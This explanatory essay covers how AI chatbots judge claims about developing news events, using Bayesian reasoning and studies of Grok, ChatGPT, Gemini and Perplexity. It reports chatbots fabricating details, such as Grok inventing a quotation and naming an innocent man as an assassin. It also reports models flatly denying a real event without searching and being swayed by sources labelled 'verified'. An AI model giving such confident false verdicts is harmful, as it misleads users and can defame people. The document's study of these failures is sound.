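# How AI systems should judge claims about events whose facts are still being established

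## What makes a recent event hard to judge, for people and for AI systems?

A developing event is a recent event whose important facts people are still finding, disputing or correcting. Airstrikes, police shootings and attempted coups all go through this stage, which can last hours or years. During this time, governments, journalists and private investigators publish conflicting accounts, some of which turn out to be wrong. AI systems now take part too, because people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (the assistant built into the social network X) what happened, long before the facts are established.

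Suppose a missile hits a building in a port city at eight in the morning. By ten, one government has accused another, the accused government has denied it, and a nine-second clip of smoke over rooftops has a million views. A user asks a chatbot who fired the missile. The chatbot has only an accusation, an official denial (a statement by an authority that an event did not happen or that the authority was not responsible for it) and a clip that nobody has checked.

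Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a bombed-out airport that spread in June 2025, in the first days after Israel's surprise airstrikes on Iran. The video drew almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 of Grok's replies and found that they varied, sometimes from one minute to the next, between "likely shows real damage" and "likely not authentic". Determining who was responsible for an event is harder than determining whether a video of it is real.

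### The parts of a claim

The sentence "Country A bombed the school on purpose and killed forty people" combines at least six claims: that something happened, where and when it happened, how many people it harmed, how it was done, who did it, and whether they intended it. Attribution is the claim that a particular person, force or state caused an event.

These parts become certain at different speeds because they rest on different evidence. An explosion in a city has thousands of witnesses, so people can often be sure within minutes that it happened. Establishing the place and time may take a few hours, until someone matches the buildings and shadows in a video to a map. Identifying the means usually requires debris or a clear view of the weapon. Attribution often depends on the means, and on knowing who owns such weapons and had them within range. Judging intent depends on orders and target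 lists that armies keep secret and outsiders may never see. The order can vary, since an army sometimes announces a strike before anyone else has located it.

Casualty counts are slow for reasons specific to them. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* describes limited access, fragmented reporting and political sensitivity during the 2025 confrontation between Israel and Iran, and notes that recording groups differ in what they set out to count. The same difficulty affected counts in a longer war a year later. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) reports at least 1,443 civilians killed between February 28 and March 23, including 217 children, and presents the figure as a minimum that will probably rise.

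Airwars, a nonprofit that records civilian harm in wars, has designed its archive around this unevenness. Its *Methodology note* (2023), written for the war in Gaza, grades attribution and harm separately. A strike is "declared" if a belligerent has accepted responsibility, "likely" if at least two sources explicitly name the same belligerent, and "contested" if the sources disagree. Harm to civilians can be "confirmed", "fair", "weak", "contested" or, if later information suggests that the original sources were wrong, "discounted". Airwars gives deaths as a range. Its researchers keep every record open to revision, and when a source raises its count from five to ten, they use the new figure.

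An incident can therefore do well on one grade and badly on another. In its guidance on harm to seafarers, Airwars rates the harm "fair" and the attribution "contested" when no source names an attacker, and lists Iran, Israel and the United States as possible belligerents. Airwars calls a case "confirmed" when a belligerent has admitted the harm, so the label depends on what the belligerent is willing to admit as well as on the evidence. Its archive lists 423 cases as confirmed and 6,422 as fair, but the lack of an admission does not make the fair cases doubtful.

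A single verdict of "true", "false" or "disputed" loses all of this. If country A did hit the school but killed twelve people, calling the claim "false" rejects a correct attribution, while calling it "true" accepts a wrong death toll. Calling it "disputed" is hardly better, because that makes the strike itself seem as doubtful as the toll.

Some evidence suggests that "mixed" verdicts are hard to interpret. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok to check a post. Among the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Two people then sorted 100 of the answers by verdict. Where both chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Across all the categories they agreed 84% of the time, and nearly all the disagreement was about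 whether an answer was mixed. The researchers also gave a sample of the mixed cases to a second AI system, made by Perplexity, which found the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 it could resolve. "Mixed" seems to cover both posts that are partly wrong and posts whose main claim is right, so a user cannot tell from the word alone whether the main claim holds.

### Sources, statements and evidence

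A source is the person, organization or account that information comes from. A statement is what the source asserts. Documentary evidence is a record of the event that others can examine, such as video, photographs, satellite images, debris or logs. A headline like "Ministry: video proves enemy strike" contains all three, and readers can easily miss that "proves" is the ministry's word and that the video may prove much less.

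Authentic evidence can be used to support a misleading claim. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a video from May 2025 of Palestinians queuing and cheering at an aid site in Rafah run by the US- and Israeli-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Many people online called the video AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no signs of that. The video also circulated as proof that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, but a crowd of hungry people cheering for food does not show that.

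A source that readers have reason to distrust can also share genuine evidence. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Readers had grounds to distrust him because the Iranian state has a long record of dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. But the photograph was genuine, and researchers could check it without relying on the minister's word.

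An AI answer may or may not show what kind of evidence supports a claim. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers included a link or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches without identifying them, so users had no way to find out whether those answers relied on a photograph or a press officer.

### Contested and uncertain

A claim is contested when some party disputes it and uncertain when the available evidence does not settle it. News reports often use "disputed" for both, but a claim can be one without being the other.

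The Minab graves photograph remained contested after its authenticity was no longer uncertain. Accounts in the Iranian diaspora opposition labelled it AI-generated, and the accusation continued to circulate after verification confirmed that the photograph was authentic. A fact can also be uncertain without being contested. When a sailor is missing after an attack on a ship, nobody knows whether the sailor is alive, even if no government denies anything. When Airwars documents such attacks live, it waits 96 hours before it assumes a death.

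Airwars grades attribution "contested" when sources name different attackers, but also when no source names one, so the label covers both disputes and missing information.

The difference between a contested claim and an uncertain one matters because anyone with a social media account can contest a claim, and a government can do it in one sentence. If an AI system treats every contested claim as uncertain, those with the most to hide can create uncertainty simply by disputing what is said about them. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that guilty parties get from the existence of convincing fakes, and an assistant that answers "this is disputed" without looking further gives them that benefit.

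### How far evidence should move a belief

Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 80%. The prior odds are the odds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

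In the port city example, suppose three forces could have fired the missile and none seems likelier than the others. The prior odds that country A fired it are then 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Around midday a better clip appears, in which the incoming missile resembles a type that only A is known to use. Suppose the chance of seeing such a clip by midday is 40% if A fired the missile. If A did not, the chance is 5%, because someone might recycle old footage, generate a fake or misidentify the missile. The likelihood ratio is 40/5 = 8, so the posterior odds are 1/2 × 8, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

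The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real cases. The result depends mostly on the 5% chance that a misleading clip of this kind would turn up. If fakes become so easy to make that this chance rises to 20%, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the probability for A is only 50%. When investigators establish a clip's provenance (where it came from, who first published it and whether anyone has altered it), they in effect bring the 20% back down.

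Once the clip exists, other accounts will repost it whether or not A is guilty, so a repost has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds almost no evidence. A system that counted two reposts as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 8 twice more, wrongly raising its estimate from 80% to 99.6% (odds of 256 to 1). It should multiply the odds again only when it finds corroboration, meaning support from sources that did not get the claim from one another.

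The ratio also depends on which part of the claim is in question. The same clip is close to conclusive evidence that a missile struck, but its ratio is only 8 on the question of who fired it. It is almost no evidence of whether A meant to hit that building, since a deliberate strike and a mistaken one look alike from the street.

### How AI systems reach recent events, and who asks them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from text that stops at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. For anything later, the system depends on retrieval, in which it searches the web or another store of data and reads the results before answering.

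How much depends on that step is clear from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, who put questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six commercial chatbots. All the models had cutoffs earlier than the events. With search, they answered 89–97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the comparison; without it, 51–61%. (Blind guessing among five options would give 20%, so background knowledge and plausible inference still carry a model some way.)

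In terms of Bayes' rule, training supplies much of the prior, such as which armies own which missiles or how a given ministry has behaved before, and retrieval supplies the new evidence. The background knowledge may be out of date, and a search at ten in the morning returns only what people had published by then, much of it copied from other statements. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering the same questions drew on materially different pools of sources, and Grok also draws on live discussion on X. Google has been more cautious with its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. It disables them for certain news queries, particularly about breaking or developing stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

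A minority of people get news from AI chatbots, but the share is growing quickly. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. Internationally, the Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%, with 17% in the youngest age group. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, gives 9% for six countries, up from 3% in 2024. The surveys differ in countries and wording, so the gap between Haner's 15% and Simon's 9% means little, but all of them show an increase. They also understate exposure to AI answers. In Simon's data, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine within the past week, most of them presumably without setting out to consult an AI about the news.

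Some of these users ask chatbots to judge a source or a claim. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35% of those who use chatbots for news use them to get the latest news, and 33% to assess whether a source is reliable. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 public exchanges with Grok on X from spring 2025. Users asked for information in 36.6% of the prompts and asked Grok to verify something in 17.8%. Four in five prompts were replies to an existing post. Wack and Warren cite a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

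### Two opposite errors

An AI system judging a recent event can go wrong by accepting claims that no one has verified. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed (2025)*, a study of how language models forecast events, found that models given news articles "frequently anchor to unverified information" and switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In one case, a model changed its forecast after reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%. AI systems can make the same mistake with images. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, found that Grok and a Gemini model had described a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

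An AI system can also go wrong by trusting whatever officials say. An official account is what a government, army, police force or other responsible body says happened. A system defaults to authority when it accepts that account because of who gives it, without weighing the evidence. For example, Airwars' archive lists 1,008 declared strikes and 3,845 likely ones. A system that waited for an admission would have nothing to say about the likely strikes, even though at least two sources had named the attacker in each case.

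These errors are opposite, but one system can make both about the same event, repeating a rumor at ten and the ministry's account at noon. In the arithmetic above, a system that repeats rumors counts the same evidence several times, and one that defaults to authority gives a single speaker a likelihood ratio so large that no footage could outweigh it.

General suspicion doesn't avoid the problem either. Alimardani and Rigot describe Iranians who, after decades of official lies, assumed in June 2025 that their government was inventing civilian deaths, and who also distrusted Israeli warnings of coming strikes, which put them in greater danger. Chatbots can also be too suspicious. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok reportedly told users that the Minab graves photograph came from a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia.

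## How well do AI systems handle events that are hours or days old?

Chatbots do well on recent news when a good outlet has already published the answer and the question contains no mistakes. They do much worse with viral images that nobody has checked yet, and worse still when they answer a question about today's news without searching.

### Same-day questions from the BBC

The best evidence for the good performance comes from Suzgun and colleagues, whose comparison of chatbots with and without search was discussed earlier. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top fifteen articles each day from six BBC services: US & Canada, French-language Africa, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each service's articles into 25 questions a day, 2,100 in all, about details such as figures, quotations or places. One question asked why NASA had cut short its first fuelling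 rehearsal for the Artemis II mission. The answer was a hydrogen leak, and the wrong options included a helium problem from the same story. The researchers asked all six chatbots the questions on the day of the news, with the chatbots' own search tools switched on.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, overall and in Hindi. It also shows the results of a separate test with false premises, which is discussed below.

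| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi | Correct despite a false premise | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | not tested | not tested |

At these rates, someone using Gemini 3 Flash would see an error about once in 22 questions, and someone using GPT-5 about once in seven. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. Newer models have since replaced all six (OpenAI, for example, has released GPT-6 Sol and later models), and current scores are probably higher.

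Multiple-choice questions overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because a model can rule out options without knowing the answer. On April 6 the researchers asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without options. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The graders, which were also language models, marked replies like "I could not find" as wrong. That is fair when the BBC has published the answer, but for a developing event it would penalize what is sometimes the best reply.

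Each answer was graded against the BBC article. If the BBC had made an early mistake, a chatbot would have scored a point for repeating it and lost one for giving the correct answer from another source. The test therefore measures how well chatbots find and report what journalists have published. That is a large part of handling recent news, but it doesn't include judging whether the journalists were right.

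Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, against 89–91% for the other services. The cause seems to be what the models retrieve rather than their language skill, since they write Hindi fluently. Answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English pages on the same topic often give different details. For instance, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered from English maritime sources, which give 10–12%. The gap is probably also wider because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which are harder in every language, and because the researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where search engines may favor English results.

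Failed retrieval also explains most of the errors. The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that reported different details, and its answer matched that source. It misread a correct source in only 3.3%. In 8.2% it had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, which was most common in Gemini 3 Pro. The three models doing the sorting all agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are rough, but retrieval failures were by far the most common cause.

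Answering from a nearby source is a particular danger with developing events, because yesterday's article about an explosion may give an outdated death toll. The researchers blamed confusion about dates for only 1.8% of errors, but they think the true share is higher, since many such mistakes were classified as sources with different details. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) points to one way this happens. Models with search often find a relevant page but answer from the short excerpt in the search results without opening it. Those answers are more likely to be out of date, and their citations are less faithful. Giving the models the relevant evidence directly reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

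### Questions that contain a mistake

People asking about breaking news often have some detail wrong. To test how chatbots respond, Suzgun and colleagues rewrote questions from the US and Canada set so that each contained one false detail. They put 100 of these to each of four chatbots, with a sixth option for insufficient information. One question asked who the six survivors were in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that had killed nine people. The BBC article had described the dead as six friends and three guides. One of the options repeated that description, although it covers nine people, not six.

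The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions from those days, but between 19% and 70% on questions with false details. GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than guessing among six options, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

Detecting a false detail in a question and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false details but often still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 detected fewer but scored higher, because its searches frequently found the right facts even when it had missed the false detail. For a developing event, detection probably matters more than answering correctly, because a user warned about a false premise can look further even if the rest of the answer is wrong.

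Each model received 100 English questions written to mislead, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch. But people asking about developing events tend to include unproven premises without meaning to. In the port city example, many people would ask "Why did country A fire on the port?" rather than "Who fired the missile?" A chatbot that replies by listing country A's motives has assumed that country A fired the missile, which no one has established.

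### Claims that nobody has checked yet

Full Fact began a harder test in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several chatbots just before publishing their article, then again once the article was online. The chatbots were Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months.

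The list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, with each claim counted once even if it fooled several chatbots. Twenty-seven of the 33 concern a picture or a video. Most of the chatbots took an AI-generated image for a real photo of the cabin window on a Ryanair flight where a passenger was nearly sucked out. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defenses in action. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. ChatGPT said a video of a fire near Glasgow's main station matched footage of a burning apartment building in Tel Aviv, and it gave the Israeli outlet, the date and the street. Such details are worrying because readers take them as a sign that someone has checked.

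Publishing a fact check often helped. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. But two Gemini models kept accepting a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok, which had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, withdrew it after the fact check appeared but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

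OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had given the models links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. The point about links is strong, since a model that can't open a post hasn't seen the picture. It is only a partial defense, though, because these systems gave verdicts, and a system that hasn't seen a picture should say so instead.

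Google complained that the models were out of date and that most people don't use AI through the developer channel. It said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them on the Gemini website. The complaint about outdated models is fair for Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made several of the errors too. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results. By then the fact checks were online for Gemini to find, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered a few weeks earlier.

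Both studies tested models from the same companies in the same months, but one found accuracy above 90% and the other found repeated errors. These results don't conflict, because the studies asked about different kinds of claims. Suzgun and colleagues sampled ordinary details from a prominent outlet, and each answer was already on the web. Full Fact chose claims because they were misleading and spreading, and asked about them before publishing its own answer. It does not report how many questions the chatbots got right, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Retrieval is a great help mainly when someone has already worked out the answer.

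A developing event usually raises both kinds of question, because its location may be online by the first evening, before anyone has checked the clips people are sharing.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The explosions began at about 2 am local time, and President Trump announced the capture a few hours later, according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with the AI search engine Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader.

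Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen", which attributed the user's belief to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, while Claude and Gemini found the news.

*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published in CJR by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, attributes the failure to the decision whether to search, rather than to that version of ChatGPT's September 2024 knowledge cutoff. When the center's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching costs money and takes time, and chatbots do not search for every question. Automated routing decides when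 they do, using rules that the companies do not disclose. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing to it.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argues in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that such models are always stuck in the past and that companies patch their mistakes one at a time. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, it was already answering correctly, which looked to him like a patch. If he is right, the Tow Center's comparison is weaker than it seems, because the system it tested on January 5 may not have been the one WIRED tested. But a patch that made ChatGPT search would still have fixed how it decides whether to search. Claude and Gemini also use models with cutoffs, and they had the news at the same hour that ChatGPT got it wrong. So I think the Tow Center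 explains this failure better, whatever the limits of language models in general.

### When silence counts as evidence

ChatGPT's answer treated the absence of any record of an invasion as evidence that none had occurred. Likelihood ratios show when that reasoning works. Suppose a user asks about an American invasion of Venezuela in 2015. If it had happened, the training data would almost certainly mention it, so the chance of finding nothing might be 1 in 1,000. If it had not happened, that chance would be close to 1. The likelihood ratio is about 1/1,000, so finding nothing is strong evidence against the claim.

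Now take an event after the cutoff. The training data holds nothing about it if it happened, and nothing if it did not:

**likelihood ratio = P(silence | it happened) / P(silence | it did not happen) = 1/1 = 1**

Silence in the training data is therefore no evidence at all about such an event.

A model can still reasonably start out doubtful, because countries rarely capture foreign presidents. Say the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The user's question is itself some evidence, since people are far more likely to ask why an invasion happened if there has been one. If they are 100 times more likely to, the odds rise to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. That is too low to believe the claim and much too high to deny it without looking. If a search then finds several news agencies reporting the capture, with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor. (These numbers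 are invented, but quite different ones would also favor searching.)

Unlike an event's absence from training data, a search that finds no reports can be evidence against a claim. Eight hours after the supposed capture of a president, an empty search would count heavily against the claim. Ten minutes after a reported explosion in a village, there may be a 90% chance that nobody has published anything even if the explosion was real. An empty search is then about 0.9 times as likely if the explosion happened as if it didn't, so it barely counts against the claim. The results for Hindi also suggest caution, because a search that returns mostly English pages may miss local reports.

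### Verdicts given in public during a crisis

On X, Grok's verdicts appear under the disputed posts. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from June 12 to 15, 2025, nearly half of which dealt with misinformation or verification.

The fake airport video described earlier shows how much Grok depended on other people's checking. At first, Grok accepted the video as showing real damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of its replies. Then X users added a correction, called a community note, under the post. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and did so 67 times. Its accuracy improved, though it still called the footage real in some replies.

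Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok judged it authentic based on accurate reports about the fighting from CNN, CBS News and others. But those reports would have existed whether or not the video was real, so they were almost no evidence of its authenticity. People also make fake videos of attacks when real attacks are happening. Grok did better with a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify the claim.

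Three months later, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. The next day Perplexity's account on X told a user that Kirk was still alive, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025). Grok described authentic video of the shooting as satire. It also said the suspect was a Utah Democrat named Michael Mallinson, citing CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, none of which had reported this. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time. An AI summary on Google falsely stated that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies, and pro-Kremlin sources used the summary as proof. Google acknowledged that the summary broke its policies but said the vast majority of queries on the topic got accurate answers.

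Google may well be right about that, because NewsGuard was collecting failures, which can't show how common they are. But some errors do much more harm than others, and naming an innocent man as an assassin is among the worst a chatbot can make. Chatbots may also have become more likely to risk such errors. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, an AFP report in The Star, cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news nearly twice as often as a year before. The auditors attributed much of the increase to chatbots answering every question, when they used to decline some.

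### Which sources models believe

A search about a developing event often returns contradictory sources. To learn which sources models follow, researchers invent facts, so that a model can't already know the answer, and vary the source they attribute them to.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and events. When the researchers attributed the tables to different sources, the models mostly favored government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when given that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

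When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, the models switched from the government's table to the user's, even though both copies named the same user. When the researchers named two different users above a single table, the models stayed with the government. Bayes' rule implies nearly the opposite, as the example of the reposted clip showed. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, all now superseded, and newer ones may do better.

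Calling a source "verified" can be enough to change a model's answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". The note flipped between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert. The researchers could also suppress deference to sources inside three of the models while leaving much of the deference to users in place. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it from accepting claims that a web page calls verified.

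In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. The more expert the person endorsing a wrong answer, the more often the models adopted it and the more confident they became. In all these experiments, the models could have reached the right answer through reasoning or memory. For an event after their training cutoff, they have no memory to check the note against.

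Newer models vary widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one part of the test, two sources disagreed, one of which had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. If there are only two possible answers, a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A model choosing the better-supported answer should therefore change its choice whenever the records are swapped.

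GPT-6 Sol did so every time. The swap moved Kimi K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. It did not change Qwen3.8-27B's choices. Yet when the researchers asked directly which source had the better record, all of these models were right at least 98% of the time, so several of them made little or no use of what they knew. Eight past reports are a small sample, so a cautious model might discount them somewhat, but ignoring them is hard to defend.

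Newer models handled copied reports better than older ones did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two messages based on the same original record with two based on separate records, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. But in a different arrangement of the evidence, using separate records shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point, so a model that distinguishes copies from corroboration in one setting may not do so in another.

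Once a trusted record settled the matter, these differences nearly disappeared, and most of the models scored between 96% and 100%. A test built on settled facts would therefore give similar scores to models that behave very differently while the facts are still in dispute. Instructions can also change the behavior. Swapping the track records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 point with the first prompt, by 26 when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and by 64 when it also organized them and added a rule for weighing evidence. A smaller Qwen model did not respond to the track records with any of these prompts.

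Even the models that respond to evidence may respond too strongly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biological research and found that they changed their stated probabilities by more than the outcomes justified, and that the order of the evidence affected their final estimates. News is a different field, but it also arrives piece by piece, often with the least reliable information first.

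### Data voids

A model's answers also depend on which sources are available. A data void is a search topic on which few or no good sources exist, so anyone who publishes on it can dominate the results. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the research organization ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked for signs of this in chatbot answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered 15 questions in each of five languages, for a total of 300 responses. About 18% of the responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of which are under EU sanctions.

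Answers cited Russian state sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral, 18% when it was slanted, and 24% when it demanded support for a pro-Russian claim. The rate also varied by topic. Nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukrainian military recruitment cited Russian state sources, while answers about war crimes relied more on the UN and Reuters. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain the difference between topics, though the study did not measure how many good sources each topic had.

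An AI system can cite a source without endorsing it, and a user who asks for evidence of Ukrainian abuses will naturally get more Russian material. But some citations were harder to excuse. For example, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and placed it among verified sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes. A reader would have had no reason to suspect that the article came from RT, and a model that ranks sources by their web address would not have detected it either.

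Almost every developing event begins as a data void, and armies and governments are well placed to fill it because their press offices can publish within minutes.

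## How do open-source investigators establish what happened, and which steps can an AI do?

Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material, such as satellite images and videos posted by bystanders, and show their steps so that others can repeat them. The best-known group is Bellingcat, which is based in the Netherlands. Newsrooms such as the New York Times and CNN do similar work.

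The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), is a guide to open-source investigation for cases that may end in court. Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*, lists its six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. An investigator preparing for a trial may have years, while someone asking a chatbot wants an answer the same evening, but both can make the same mistakes. Each step of the method removes a particular kind of mistake.

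### From a clip to a finding

Investigators first save the material, because platforms delete violent videos and frightened witnesses take theirs down. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, advises downloading the original file instead of recording the screen. A screen recording has lower quality and loses the metadata, the details that a phone stores with a video, such as the time of filming. Many investigators also compute a hash, a string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. OHCHR warns that information collected or preserved by unsound methods cannot count as reliable for establishing facts in a case. Saving files properly can take a lot of work. When a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Bellingcat logged hundreds of clips in a spreadsheet and still had a backlog of 250 files, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.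 Proper preservation protects a file from loss and later tampering, but it doesn't show that the file was authentic when investigators saved it.

The next step is to trace the material to its first upload. In the port city example, the clip with a million views is probably a copy, and whoever copied it may have cropped it or added a false caption. Snopes, a fact-checking site, asks who took or posted an image, in what context, where and when, and when it first appeared online. Finding the first upload removes errors introduced by copying, but the first uploader may still have been dishonest, and the earliest copy an investigator can find may not be the earliest that exists.

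Investigators also search for older copies of the footage, usually by running still frames through a reverse image search. If the smoke clip was online in 2021, it doesn't show this morning's strike. Finding no older copy is weaker evidence, because the search can miss old footage if the search engine never indexed it or someone has flipped the picture.

Geolocation means working out where a camera stood from what it recorded. Georgia Tech describes how the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where street photos were taken, does this. He starts with features that stay the same across a whole country, such as roads and electricity poles, then uses vegetation and architecture to narrow the place down. A player can stop at a good guess, but an investigator has to find the exact spot from which, for example, a water tower would appear to the left of a minaret, and then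 check the windows, road markings and slope of the hill against maps and satellite images. Each match makes coincidence less likely. Investigators can use geolocation to catch real videos attributed to the wrong town, but it doesn't show when the videos were filmed.

Satellite images can arrive late. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that free images of these areas from two European satellite systems were appearing 24 hours late. The delay hardly matters to a court, but it means that someone asking about an event on the first evening can't yet get an answer based on those images.

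For the time of day, investigators often use shadows. On flat ground,

**shadow length / object height = 1 / tan(sun's elevation)**

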